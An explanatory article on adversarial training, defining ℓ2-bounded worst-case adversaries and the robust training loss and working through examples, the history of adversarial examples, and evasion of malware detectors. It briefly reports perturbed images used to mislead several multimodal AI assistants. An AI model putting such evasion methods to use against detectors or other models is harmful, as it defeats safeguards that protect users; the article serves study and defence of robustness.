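# Worst-case ℓ2-bounded adversaries and the robust training loss

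## Learning from examples and small changes to the input

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that its answers stay correct under small, deliberate changes to the input. Image classifiers and many other models are vulnerable to such changes. Altering a photograph's pixel values by too little for a person to notice can often make a classifier give a wrong answer about a picture it had previously recognised. To train against this, a developer limits how much an input may change and then looks for the most damaging change within that limit. One natural limit is a cap on the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the change. A worst-case ℓ2-bounded adversary is a rule that always finds the most damaging change under this cap, and the robust training loss is the model's average error on the resulting inputs.

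### The training loss and gradient descent

Supervised learning starts from a training set of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its correct label. An input is a list of d numbers. A grey-scale image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 pixels with one brightness value each, so d = 784. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard collection, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. The label may be a class ("7", "truck") or a number.

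The model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x) and depends on adjustable numbers, the weights W. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores how far the output is from the label y. A simple example is the absolute difference |f(x) − y|. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The later sections follow the definitions in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020), which allow any loss that is never negative, equals zero when output and label agree, is convex in the output, and never changes by more than the output does. The absolute difference meets all of these conditions, but squared error fails the last one.

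Averaging the loss over the training set gives the standard training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Statisticians also call the average loss on the training examples the empirical risk. Developers care about the risk, which is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, but they can't compute it from a finite sample, so training lowers the empirical risk instead.

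Gradient descent is the usual way to lower it. The gradient ∇L collects the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each step moves the weights a little way against it:

$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}(f_W,S)$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take the model f(x) = wx with w = 0 and a single training example, x = 2 with label 1. Under absolute loss the model is wrong by 1. Raising w slightly lowers the loss twice as fast as w rises, so the gradient is −2, and a step with η = 0.1 takes w to 0.2. The output is then 0.4 and the loss 0.6. Real networks have millions of weights or more, but the step is the same.

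The networks in the convergence theorems further on have two layers and compute

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\max\big(\langle w_r,x\rangle+b_r,\;0\big)$$

Each of the m terms is a hidden neuron. It multiplies each entry of the input by the matching weight in its own vector w_r, adds up the products (the inner product ⟨w_r, x⟩) and adds a constant bias b_r. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs 0 if the total is negative and the total unchanged otherwise. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a coefficient a_r and sums the results. The number of hidden neurons, m, is the network's width. The graph of the network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases where neurons switch on or off, so a wider network can bend in more places. Zhang and colleagues train only the vectors w_r and leave every a_r and b_r at its random starting value.

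### Measuring the size of a change

Two ways of measuring a change to an input recur throughout this subject. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single entry. For the change v = (0.3, −0.4, 0),

$$\|v\|_2=\sqrt{0.09+0.16+0}=0.5,\qquad \|v\|_\infty=0.4$$

A cap of 0.4 therefore excludes v under the ℓ2 norm but allows it under the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ cap would also allow (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which has Euclidean length 0.69. An ℓ∞ cap applies the same limit to each entry separately, whereas under an ℓ2 cap, a larger change to one entry leaves less room for changes to the others.

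The gap widens with the number of entries d, because the ℓ2 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ∞ norm. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ℓ∞ cap of 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as the most common choice for CIFAR images. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about 55 times the cap. A radius is therefore meaningless without its norm, and results under different norms cannot be compared by radius alone.

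### Why a low training loss gives no protection nearby

The standard training loss depends only on the model's outputs at the n training points. Two models that agree at those points therefore have the same loss, even if their outputs differ at inputs very close by.

A ReLU network of width three is enough to show it. Let the input be a single number, and let the training set hold two examples, x = 0 and x = 1, both with label 0. Consider the network

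$$f(x)=100\max(x-0.01,0)-200\max(x-0.02,0)+100\max(x-0.03,0)$$

Its output is 0 up to x = 0.01, rises to 1 at x = 0.02, falls back to 0 at x = 0.03 and stays there. It fits both training examples exactly, so the standard training loss is zero and gradient descent makes no further changes. Yet at x = 0.02, a change of 0.02 from the first training input, the output is 1, and so is the loss if the label should still be 0.

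In one dimension, a modest test set would reveal the spike, because one in fifty random inputs between 0 and 1 lands on it. Testing is a much weaker safeguard in 784 or 3,072 dimensions, where a region of wrong answers can pass close to every test image and still fill so little of the space that no test image falls inside it.

This network is a contrived example, designed to fail. People long had decent reason to expect trained networks to do better, because a tiny change to a photograph does not normally change what it shows, and many learning methods assume that a model will give similar outputs for nearby inputs.

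### The discovery of adversarial examples

Security researchers encountered the problem first because spam filters and malware detectors have real opponents. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes a general attack that requires only that the classifier's score have a gradient. Earlier methods for evading a trained classifier had covered only linear classifiers and a restricted family of others. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and uses gradient descent on the input, with the weights fixed, to lower the classifier's "malicious" score. Whenever the sample moves beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attacker pulls it back.

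In a demonstration on digits by Biggio and colleagues, a linear classifier reliably took an altered 3 for a 7, although the image only weakly resembled a 7. Their more practical test used PDF files, which the detectors judged by counting keywords in the file's structure. Deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF, so they only added keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector tuned to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Neural networks at first looked much harder to fool because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow and stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the sample towards known harmless files, evasion became considerably easier. The first result had reflected the weakness of the attack, and the same could be true of any experiment in which a model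 appears to resist.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it by using a standard numerical optimizer to trade off the norm of the change against the loss for the wrong label. For every network and sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. The table gives some of their MNIST results. The fourth column is the average ℓ2 norm of the changes that brought accuracy on the training set down to 0%, which we get by multiplying the paper's root-mean-square change per pixel by √784 = 28. For scale, turning one black pixel white is a change of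 norm 1. The last column gives the error rate under random noise of norm about 8.4.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Length of change for 0% accuracy | Error under random noise of length 8.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, light weight penalty | 6.7% | 7.4% | 1.7 | 15.6% |
| Linear classifier, very heavy weight penalty | 21.2% | 20% | 3.9 | 22.7% |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 | 0% | 1.64% | 1.6 | 5% |
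| Network, two hidden layers of 200 | 0% | 1.54% | 1.8 | 4.3% |

The third row shows the spike in a real network. The network made no training errors, but it got every training image wrong after changes of average length 1.6, while random noise five times as long caused errors on only one image in twenty. The direction of a change matters far more than its length here, so testing a model with random noise greatly overstates its robustness. The linear rows show that depth is not the cause. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes the same point against the habit of treating the problem as a flaw specific to deep networks. The most heavily penalised linear model did need changes more than twice as long, but it already misclassified a fifth of the unmodified images.

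Altered images made for one network can also fool another network trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They took altered images made for a network trained on the first half and scaled the changes to a length of about 2.8. A network trained only on the second half misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. An attacker can therefore create altered images using their own model and use them against someone else's.

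Current models still have this weakness. Salvatore and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly and 0% under attack at the usual 8/255 cap. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 with images they had perturbed to fool publicly available models.

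Researchers still disagree about why trained networks have such regions so close to ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the regions are extremely improbable yet lie near virtually every test case, but they admitted that they did not know how common the regions are. They were more certain that a small enough bound on how fast the output can change as the input moves would guarantee that there are no adversarial examples within a given distance. In the width-three network above, the steepest slope is 100, so a change of 0.01 can shift the output by 1. They computed such a bound for each of eight layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. The product of these bounds, leaving out the normalization layers, is roughly 790,000. A bound that large does not prove that adversarial examples exist. Minimizing the standard training loss does not by itself keep the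 bound small.

The other remedy is to train on the altered inputs. Biggio and colleagues mentioned this option, and Szegedy and colleagues tried it on MNIST. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set and got a small network's test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a weight penalty. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They measured this gain on unmodified test images, so it doesn't show how well the network resisted new attacks. The method was also hard to use because each new adversarial example required a separate, slow optimization.

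### Planning for the worst case

The idea of choosing an action by its worst outcome is older than adversarial training. In his first paper on decision theory, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed picking the procedure whose maximum risk is smallest; according to a biography hosted by the University of St Andrews, opinions differ on how much he owed to John von Neumann's work of 1928. Wald returned to the principle in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945), and his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats it alongside the alternative of minimizing an average risk. Robust optimization applies the same idea to planning with uncertain data. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) explains that the planner specifies a set of values the uncertain quantity may take, without assigning them probabilities, and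 judges each decision by its worst outcome over that set. Soyster proposed the approach in 1973, and *Robust Optimization* (2009), by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, was the first comprehensive book on it. The approach is motivated by a problem that Borchers (2009) described in a review of that book, which is that a solution that is optimal for the assumed data may be infeasible or far from optimal for the real data. However, a very large uncertainty set yields decisions too conservative to be useful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace their min-max version of adversarial training back through this work to Wald. Their version takes the maximum only over the permitted changes to each input and still averages over the examples, so a model can have a low robust training loss and remain very vulnerable on a few of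 them.

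## Defining the bounded adversary and the robust training loss

To define a "worst case", one must say exactly which changes are allowed and how to score the result. Zhang and colleagues do this by defining the loss function, the adversary and the robust training loss. In the conference version, they add that they consider only ℓ2 changes, to keep the theory simple.

### The loss function

In symbols, the four conditions on the loss are, for outputs u and v, a label y and any t between 0 and 1:

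$$\ell(u,y)\ge 0,\qquad \ell(y,y)=0,\qquad |\ell(u,y)-\ell(v,y)|\le |u-v|,$$
$$\ell\big(tu+(1-t)v,\;y\big)\le t\,\ell(u,y)+(1-t)\,\ell(v,y)$$

Zhang and colleagues call such a function a Lipschitz convex regression loss. "Lipschitz" refers to the third condition and "convex" to the fourth, which means the function's graph bends upwards or runs straight. The network outputs a single number, and the labels are numbers between −1 and 1, so a two-class problem can label its classes −1 and 1.

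Setting v = y in the third condition gives ℓ(u, y) ≤ |u − y|, so the absolute difference is the largest loss in the class. If a network's output stays within ε of the label throughout some region, its loss there is therefore at most ε under every loss function in the class.

Convexity also simplifies the adversary's problem. A convex loss that is zero at y and never negative can't fall as the output moves away from y in either direction. The worst output that the network produces in some region is therefore either the lowest or the highest, so an adversary only has to compare those two.

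### The permitted inputs

Every input, perturbed or not, must lie in the permitted input set

$$\mathcal{X}=\{x\in\mathbb{R}^d:\ \|x\|_2=1,\ x_d=\tfrac12\}$$

The last entry contributes 1/4 to the squared length, so the squares of the other d − 1 entries add up to 3/4. 𝒳 is therefore a sphere of radius √3/2 ≈ 0.866 in d − 1 dimensions. When d = 3, it is a circle, like the 30th parallel on a globe of radius 1.

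Photographs do not come as unit vectors with a last entry of 1/2, but padding can turn them into such vectors. First, scale the data so that no input is longer than √3/2. For CIFAR-10 photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1, dividing every value by 64 always suffices, because the longest possible photograph has length √3072 ≈ 55.4. Next, append a filler entry that brings the squared length up to exactly 3/4. Finally, append the constant 1/2. A photograph u becomes

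$$x=\Big(u,\ \sqrt{\tfrac34-\|u\|_2^2},\ \tfrac12\Big)$$

and d rises from 3,072 to 3,074. The scaling changes the meaning of the radius. A change of length 1.74 in the original pixel values, which is what the usual 8/255 cap allows, shrinks to 0.027 after division by 64.

The two conditions that define 𝒳 remove two degrees of freedom and the padding adds two entries, so the adversary can still change a photograph in all 3,072 pixel directions. Some changes use more of ρ than others, because lengthening the photograph shrinks the filler, and that shrinkage also counts towards ρ. If a scaled photograph has length 0.6, its filler is about 0.62, and brightening the whole picture by a small length t uses about 1.4t of ρ. A change of length t at right angles to the photograph barely alters its length, so it uses only about t. A photograph of length √3/2 has no filler left, so it can't get any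 longer.

Apart from that, 𝒳 rules out any change to the constant entry or to the overall length of the padded vector. Unlike the attacks by Szegedy and colleagues, it doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so some points of 𝒳 don't correspond to any actual photograph.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) had already used the same two conditions for standard training in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*. They said this simplified the presentation, because with a constant entry in every input, the functions that the network has to learn need no separate bias terms. The constant entry also gives each neuron a trainable bias. The neuron's explicit bias stays frozen, but training adjusts its weight on the last entry, which is always 1/2, so half of that weight acts as a bias.

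The constant entry is also useful in adversarial training because it is the only part of the input that an adversary can't alter. To show that a robust network exists, Zhang and colleagues start from random weights and change only each neuron's weight on the last entry. An adversary can still alter which neurons are switched on, but it can't alter how much this change adds at each neuron that is on. Zhang and colleagues state in a footnote that the analysis also works without the padding if the hidden layer includes bias terms.

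### The perturbation set is a cap on a sphere

For an input x and a radius ρ > 0, the perturbation set is

$$\mathcal{B}_2(x,\rho)=\{\tilde x:\ \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho\}\cap\mathcal{X}$$

The first part is a solid ball around x, and intersecting it with 𝒳 leaves only the piece of the sphere inside the ball. Both x and x̃ have length 1, so

$$\|\tilde x-x\|_2^2=\|\tilde x\|_2^2+\|x\|_2^2-2\langle x,\tilde x\rangle=2-2\langle x,\tilde x\rangle$$

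and the distance is at most ρ exactly when ⟨x, x̃⟩ ≥ 1 − ρ²/2. With ρ = 0.05 the inner product has to be at least 0.99875. Zhang and colleagues rely on this equivalence because it reduces the question of whether x̃ is close to x to a condition on a single number.

Points of a sphere whose inner product with x exceeds a threshold form a cap centred on x. The angular radius of the cap follows from the length of a chord. On a sphere of radius R, two points separated by an angle θ, measured at the centre, are 2R·sin(θ/2) apart. Setting this equal to ρ with R = √3/2 gives

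$$\theta=2\arcsin\!\Big(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt3}\Big)$$

For ρ = 0.05, the angle θ, measured at the centre of 𝒳, (0, …, 0, 1/2), is about 3.3 degrees. Measured at the origin, the angle between x and the rim of the cap is about 2.9 degrees. A cap this small is almost flat, with its rim only 0.0014 below the plane tangent to the sphere at x.

Points in 𝒳 are at most √3 ≈ 1.73 apart, so at that radius the cap covers all of 𝒳. When d is large, two random points in 𝒳 are about √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 apart. Zhang and colleagues say that ρ is at most 1/20 in practice, far below the typical distance between random points.

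### The adversary and what it knows

A ρ-bounded adversary is a function that takes an input, a label and a network and returns a point of the perturbation set:

$$\mathcal{A}:\mathcal{X}\times\mathbb{R}\times\mathcal{F}\to\mathcal{X},\qquad \mathcal{A}(x,y,f)\in\mathcal{B}_2(x,\rho)$$

where ℱ is the class of two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden neurons. The input x determines which cap the answer must come from. The label y determines which outputs are bad. If the network gives 0.2 at x, an adversary facing the label 1 has reason to push the output down, and one facing the label −1 has reason to push it up. The network f comes complete with all its weights, so the definition covers an attacker who knows everything about the model. In training this is realistic, since the developer makes the attacks.

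An adversary may ignore any of these arguments. The rule that always returns x unchanged ignores both y and f, and it is ρ-bounded for every ρ. A rule that picks one point of the cap for each training input and always returns that point is also ρ-bounded. Training against it amounts to training on a slightly altered dataset.

The worst-case adversary uses all three:

$$\mathcal{A}^*(x,y,f)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\tilde x\in\mathcal{B}_2(x,\rho)}\ell\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)$$

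The definition doesn't limit computing time, so A* is a legitimate adversary even when nobody can calculate its output, as is normally the case for neural networks. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) state the same objective in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, the maximum loss over an ℓ2 ball, averaged over the examples. They observe that the inner maximum can only be approximated unless the loss is concave in the input.

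The limit ρ applies to each example separately, so an adversary can't move one photograph further than ρ by leaving another unchanged. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues mostly study a different adversary, which may move points any distance but incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance. It can then move a point far where doing so raises the loss a great deal, and leave other points where they are.

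### The adversarial dataset and the robust losses

Applying the adversary to every training example gives the adversarial dataset:

$$\mathcal{A}(S,f)=\{(\mathcal{A}(x_i,y_i,f),\,y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$$

The robust training loss against A is the standard training loss computed on this dataset instead of on S:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}(f)=\mathcal{L}\big(f,\mathcal{A}(S,f)\big)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f(\mathcal{A}(x_i,y_i,f)),\,y_i\big)$$

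For the worst-case adversary, each term is the maximum over a cap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}^*}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\tilde x_i\in\mathcal{B}_2(x_i,\rho)}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)$$

The network f appears twice in 𝓛(f, A(S, f)) because the adversary perturbs the dataset to attack f, and the loss is then computed for f on the perturbed data. Changing the weights therefore changes the dataset as well as the outputs. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) proves the corresponding identity for the expected loss on new data. Moving every input to its worst point produces a new distribution, which also depends on the model, and the ordinary risk under this distribution equals the adversarial risk under the original one.

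The label y_i goes into the adversarial dataset exactly as it came out of the training set. This assumes that a change of length ρ never alters the right answer, and the assumption fails when two training inputs with different labels are so close that their caps share a point z. Under absolute loss,

$$|f(z)-y_i|+|f(z)-y_j|\ \ge\ |y_i-y_j|$$

for every network f. If the labels are 1 and −1, that pair alone adds at least 2/n to the worst-case robust training loss, and no amount of training will remove it. The convergence theorems exclude such pairs by requiring a minimum distance between training inputs.

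Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, find no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk and sort the existing ones into families. In the "corrupted-instance" family, which includes the definition of Zhang and colleagues, the moved input keeps its original label. A classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on unmodified data can then still have positive adversarial risk, and zero risk requires the two classes to be at least twice the radius apart. In the "exact-in-the-ball" family, the classifier's prediction is compared with the moved input's own true label. This is arguably closer to what people mean by a mistake, but a developer would need to know the true label at every point of every cap, and the training set gives it only at the centres.

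### Whether a worst point exists, and whether there is only one

The definition of A* requires some point of the cap to have the highest loss. Such a point always exists here, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. The cap is bounded, and it is closed because it includes its rim. The network is continuous because it is a finite sum of ReLUs, and so the loss is continuous too. Without the rim, there might be no point with the highest loss, because the loss could keep rising towards the edge.

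The expected loss under attack for a whole population is harder to define than the robust training loss, which is an average of n numbers. Pydi and Jog show that the set of inputs within a given distance of a classifier's decision region may be so irregular that it has no well-defined probability, even when the region itself has one. In ordinary Euclidean space, they avoid this problem by using Lebesgue measurable sets.

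Zhang and colleagues write A* as if the argmax were a single point, but several points of a cap can share the highest loss. If the network fits a label perfectly throughout a cap, the loss is zero everywhere in it, so every point is a worst point, including x itself. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues are more careful in their penalized version, where they treat the argmax as a set and the adversary as a rule that selects one member. They note that a strong enough penalty on distance makes the maximizer unique, but it also keeps the moved points so close to the originals that the adversarial risk approaches the ordinary risk.

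Ties have no effect on the worst-case robust training loss, because all tied points have the same loss by definition. They do affect the adversarial dataset, and through it the next training step. Let d = 3, take the linear model f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with w = (0, 1, 0), and let the only training input be x = (0.866, 0, 0.5) with label 0. The output is the second entry of the input, so under absolute loss with ρ = 0.05 the worst points are the two ends of the arc:

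$$\tilde x_+=(0.865,\ 0.050,\ 0.5),\qquad \tilde x_-=(0.865,\ -0.050,\ 0.5)$$

Both ends have a loss of 0.050. The gradient with respect to w is x̃₊ at the first end and −x̃₋ = (−0.865, 0.050, −0.5) at the second, so the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. If the tie-breaking rule picks x̃₊, a gradient step with η = 0.01 lowers the loss there to 0.040 but raises the loss at x̃₋ to 0.060. The step increases the worst-case loss even though x̃₊ was an exact maximizer of the loss before the step.

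This conflicts with a claim by Mądry and colleagues, who deduce from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the gradient at an inner maximizer, if that gradient is nonzero, lowers the maximum. The deduction is sound when the maximizer is unique. (The absolute loss has a kink at zero, but smoothing it would change nothing at either end of the arc.) *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes work by Latorre and colleagues (2023) that identified the same failure, which occurs because the best direction depends on all the worst points together. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) sets out the general form of Danskin's theorem, which accordingly uses every weighted average of the gradients at the maximizers. In the example, the plain average of the two gradients is (0, 0.050, 0), and a step against it lowers the loss at both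 ends. Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties can cause the same failure because a step of ordinary size can easily lift the second-worst point above the worst.

### How the losses compare

Four facts about the losses follow almost directly from the definitions. They hold for every network f and every training set in 𝒳.

No ρ-bounded adversary gives a higher loss than the worst-case one. For each i, the point A(x_i, y_i, f) lies in the cap around x_i, so its loss is at most the maximum over that cap. Averaging over the examples gives

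$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}(f)\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}^*}(f)$$

The standard training loss can't exceed the worst-case loss. Each x_i belongs to its own cap, so the adversary may leave every input unchanged, which gives the loss 𝓛(f, S).

Raising ρ never lowers the worst-case loss. A larger cap contains the smaller one, and a maximum can't fall when more points become available.

If ρ is 0, each cap shrinks to the single point x_i and the worst-case loss equals the standard loss.

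The third fact holds only for the worst-case adversary. The earlier width-three network has a spike between 0.01 and 0.03 and two training inputs, 0 and 1, both with label 0. Any real number is a permitted input. For this network, the table compares the worst-case adversary with one that always moves the input to the right by exactly ρ.

| ρ | Standard training loss | Loss against "move right by ρ" | Worst-case loss |
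|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The losses do not exceed 0.5 because only the input at 0 has a spike within reach. Beyond ρ = 0.02 the simple adversary overshoots the peak, and by 0.03 it finds no error. An attack that follows the gradient gives a loss of 0 at every radius because it stalls on the flat stretches around both training inputs. The first attack by Biggio and colleagues stalled in the same way on neural networks.

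The robust training loss against a weak adversary can even be lower than the standard training loss. Suppose the training set is the single input 0.02 with label 0. The standard loss is 1. An adversary that moves the input right by 0.01 lowers the loss to 0, while the worst-case adversary leaves the input where it is and the loss at 1. Real attacks do not usually lower the loss, but the definition of a ρ-bounded adversary allows it. If the robust training loss against A is lower than the standard loss, A must be weak, because leaving the inputs unchanged would have been a better attack.

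In practice, any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case robust training loss. A developer can raise the bound by running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each example. This combination is also a ρ-bounded adversary, and it is at least as strong as each attack in it. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the average loss over random choices within a cap can't exceed the maximum. Pydi and Jog compare adversaries that move each input to one fixed place with more general ones that may choose at random or shift the whole distribution. In general, the more general adversaries are stronger, but on a finite training set with a continuous model, all of them achieve the same loss, which is the average of the maxima.

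The first inequality also covers datasets made for a different network. Let g be another network and A any ρ-bounded adversary. The points of A(S, g) still lie in the right caps, so

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f,\mathcal{A}(S,g)\big)\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}^*}(f)$$

If a fixed network has a worst-case loss of at most ε, its loss is at most ε on every adversarial dataset that training produces, including those built to attack a different network. Zhang and colleagues use this step in their convergence proof.

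### The earlier definitions of Gao and colleagues

Much of this framework comes from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. They allow more general attacks, using a function that assigns each input a perturbation set of any shape, with the ℓ2 ball as an example. The sets must be compatible with the data, meaning that if the perturbation sets of two training inputs overlap, the inputs must have the same label. This rules out the unavoidable loss that conflicting labels would cause.

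| | Gao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | Unit vectors | Unit vectors with last entry 1/2 |
| Perturbation set | Any shape, if compatible with the labels | Points of 𝒳 within ℓ2 distance ρ |
| Adversary | Perturbation function A(W, x) | ρ-bounded adversary A(x, y, f) |
| Average loss against A | Surrogate loss | Robust training loss with respect to A |
| Average loss against A* | Robust loss | Worst-case robust training loss |
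| Conditions on the loss | Lipschitz, smooth, convex, ℓ(y, y) = 0 | 1-Lipschitz, convex, non-negative, ℓ(y, y) = 0 |

Gao and colleagues use "robust loss" to mean the worst-case loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues also use it for the loss against a particular adversary, which may be much lower.

The perturbation function of Gao and colleagues does not take the label as an argument, although their worst-case attack depends on it. On a training set, the input determines the label, because compatible data never contain the same input with two different labels. The later definition takes y explicitly, so it also works for inputs outside the training set.

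The absolute difference meets Zhang and colleagues' definition of a loss but not Gao and colleagues', because it has a kink at zero. However, Gao and colleagues note that their main convergence proof does not use the condition ℓ(y, y) = 0, so it also applies to cross-entropy.

Gao and colleagues also point out that the surrogate loss need not be continuous in the weights. A tiny change in the weights can make an attack jump from one part of the perturbation set to another, where the loss may be quite different. The worst-case loss is continuous, because if a change in the weights moves the network's output by at most δ at every permitted input, each loss moves by at most δ, and so does each maximum. Training with a practical attack therefore involves a less regular function than the one in the definition of A*, and a convergence proof that covers every adversary cannot assume continuity.

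## Exact calculation: the worst-case point and the loss it adds

As noted above, an adversary facing a convex loss only has to compare the lowest and the highest output in the perturbation set, u₋ and u₊. This also holds for squared error and two-class cross-entropy, because every output in between is a weighted average of those two, and convexity keeps its loss from exceeding the larger of theirs. For absolute error, that larger loss has a simple form:

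$$\max_{\tilde x}|f(\tilde x)-y|=\Big|\frac{u_-+u_+}{2}-y\Big|+\frac{u_+-u_-}{2}$$

This is the error at the midpoint of the output range plus half the width of the range.

With more than two classes, the network produces a score for each class, and cross-entropy depends on each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. In *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) maximize each of these differences separately over the perturbation set and substitute the maxima into the loss. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which it can exceed because the differences may reach their maxima at different points. With two classes there is only one difference, so the bound is exact.

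### A linear model on a full ball

For a linear model f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, both extremes have a formula. Suppose first that the adversary may use the whole ball of radius ρ around x, without the restriction to 𝒳. A change δ alters the output by ⟨w, δ⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\langle w,\delta\rangle|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\le\rho\,\|w\|_2$$

Both sides are equal when δ has length ρ and points along w or directly against it. The outputs therefore range from ⟨w, x⟩ − ρ‖w‖ to ⟨w, x⟩ + ρ‖w‖. The midpoint of this range is the original output, so under absolute error the worst-case loss is

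$$|\langle w,x\rangle-y|+\rho\,\|w\|_2$$

The loss rises by exactly ρ‖w‖, whatever the input and its label.

For classification with labels ±1, the usual losses depend on the margin y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the model is right, and they fall as the margin grows. Such a loss has the form φ(−y⟨w, x⟩) with φ increasing. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, has φ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The adversary then has only one extreme to look for, the lowest margin:

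$$\tilde x=x-\rho\,y\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2},\qquad y\langle w,\tilde x\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\rho\,\|w\|_2$$

All examples with the same label move by the same amount in the same direction. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, state the resulting worst-case loss as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\varphi\big(-y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle\big)=\varphi\big(-y\langle w,x\rangle+\rho\,\|w\|_2\big)$$

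If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, then the input (1, 0.5) with label 1 has margin 5. An attack with ρ = 0.2 moves the input to (0.88, 0.34), which lowers the margin to 4 and raises the logistic loss from 0.007 to 0.018. Dividing the margin by ‖w‖ gives the distance from the input to the decision boundary, which is 1 before the attack and 0.8 after it. Of the correctly classified examples, an attack of radius ρ can therefore flip only those within ρ of the boundary.

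*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) also gives the best attack for other norms. Under an ℓ∞ cap, the adversary changes every entry by the full ρ, and the margin falls by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, the margin falls by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, compared with 1 under the ℓ2 cap.

### The difference from a weight penalty

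Developers often add a weight penalty, such as λ‖w‖ or λ‖w‖², to the standard training loss to discourage large weights. For a linear model under absolute error, worst-case training is the same as adding the penalty λ‖w‖ with λ = ρ, because every example's loss, and therefore the average loss, rises by ρ‖w‖.

Under squared error the two already differ. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives the worst-case loss as the square of the absolute error plus ρ‖w‖. If e is the error on the unmodified example, this expands to

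$$\big(|e|+\rho\|w\|_2\big)^2=e^2+2\rho\,|e|\,\|w\|_2+\rho^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The last term is an ordinary squared penalty. The middle term is larger for examples that the model already fits badly.

In classification, the term ρ‖w‖ is inside φ, and its effect depends strongly on the example. The table shows the logistic loss for three margins when ρ‖w‖ = 1.

| Margin before the attack | Standard loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
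|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 6.002 | 0.996 |

A weight penalty would add the same amount to the loss in each row, but the attack adds almost nothing when the model classifies the example correctly by a wide margin.

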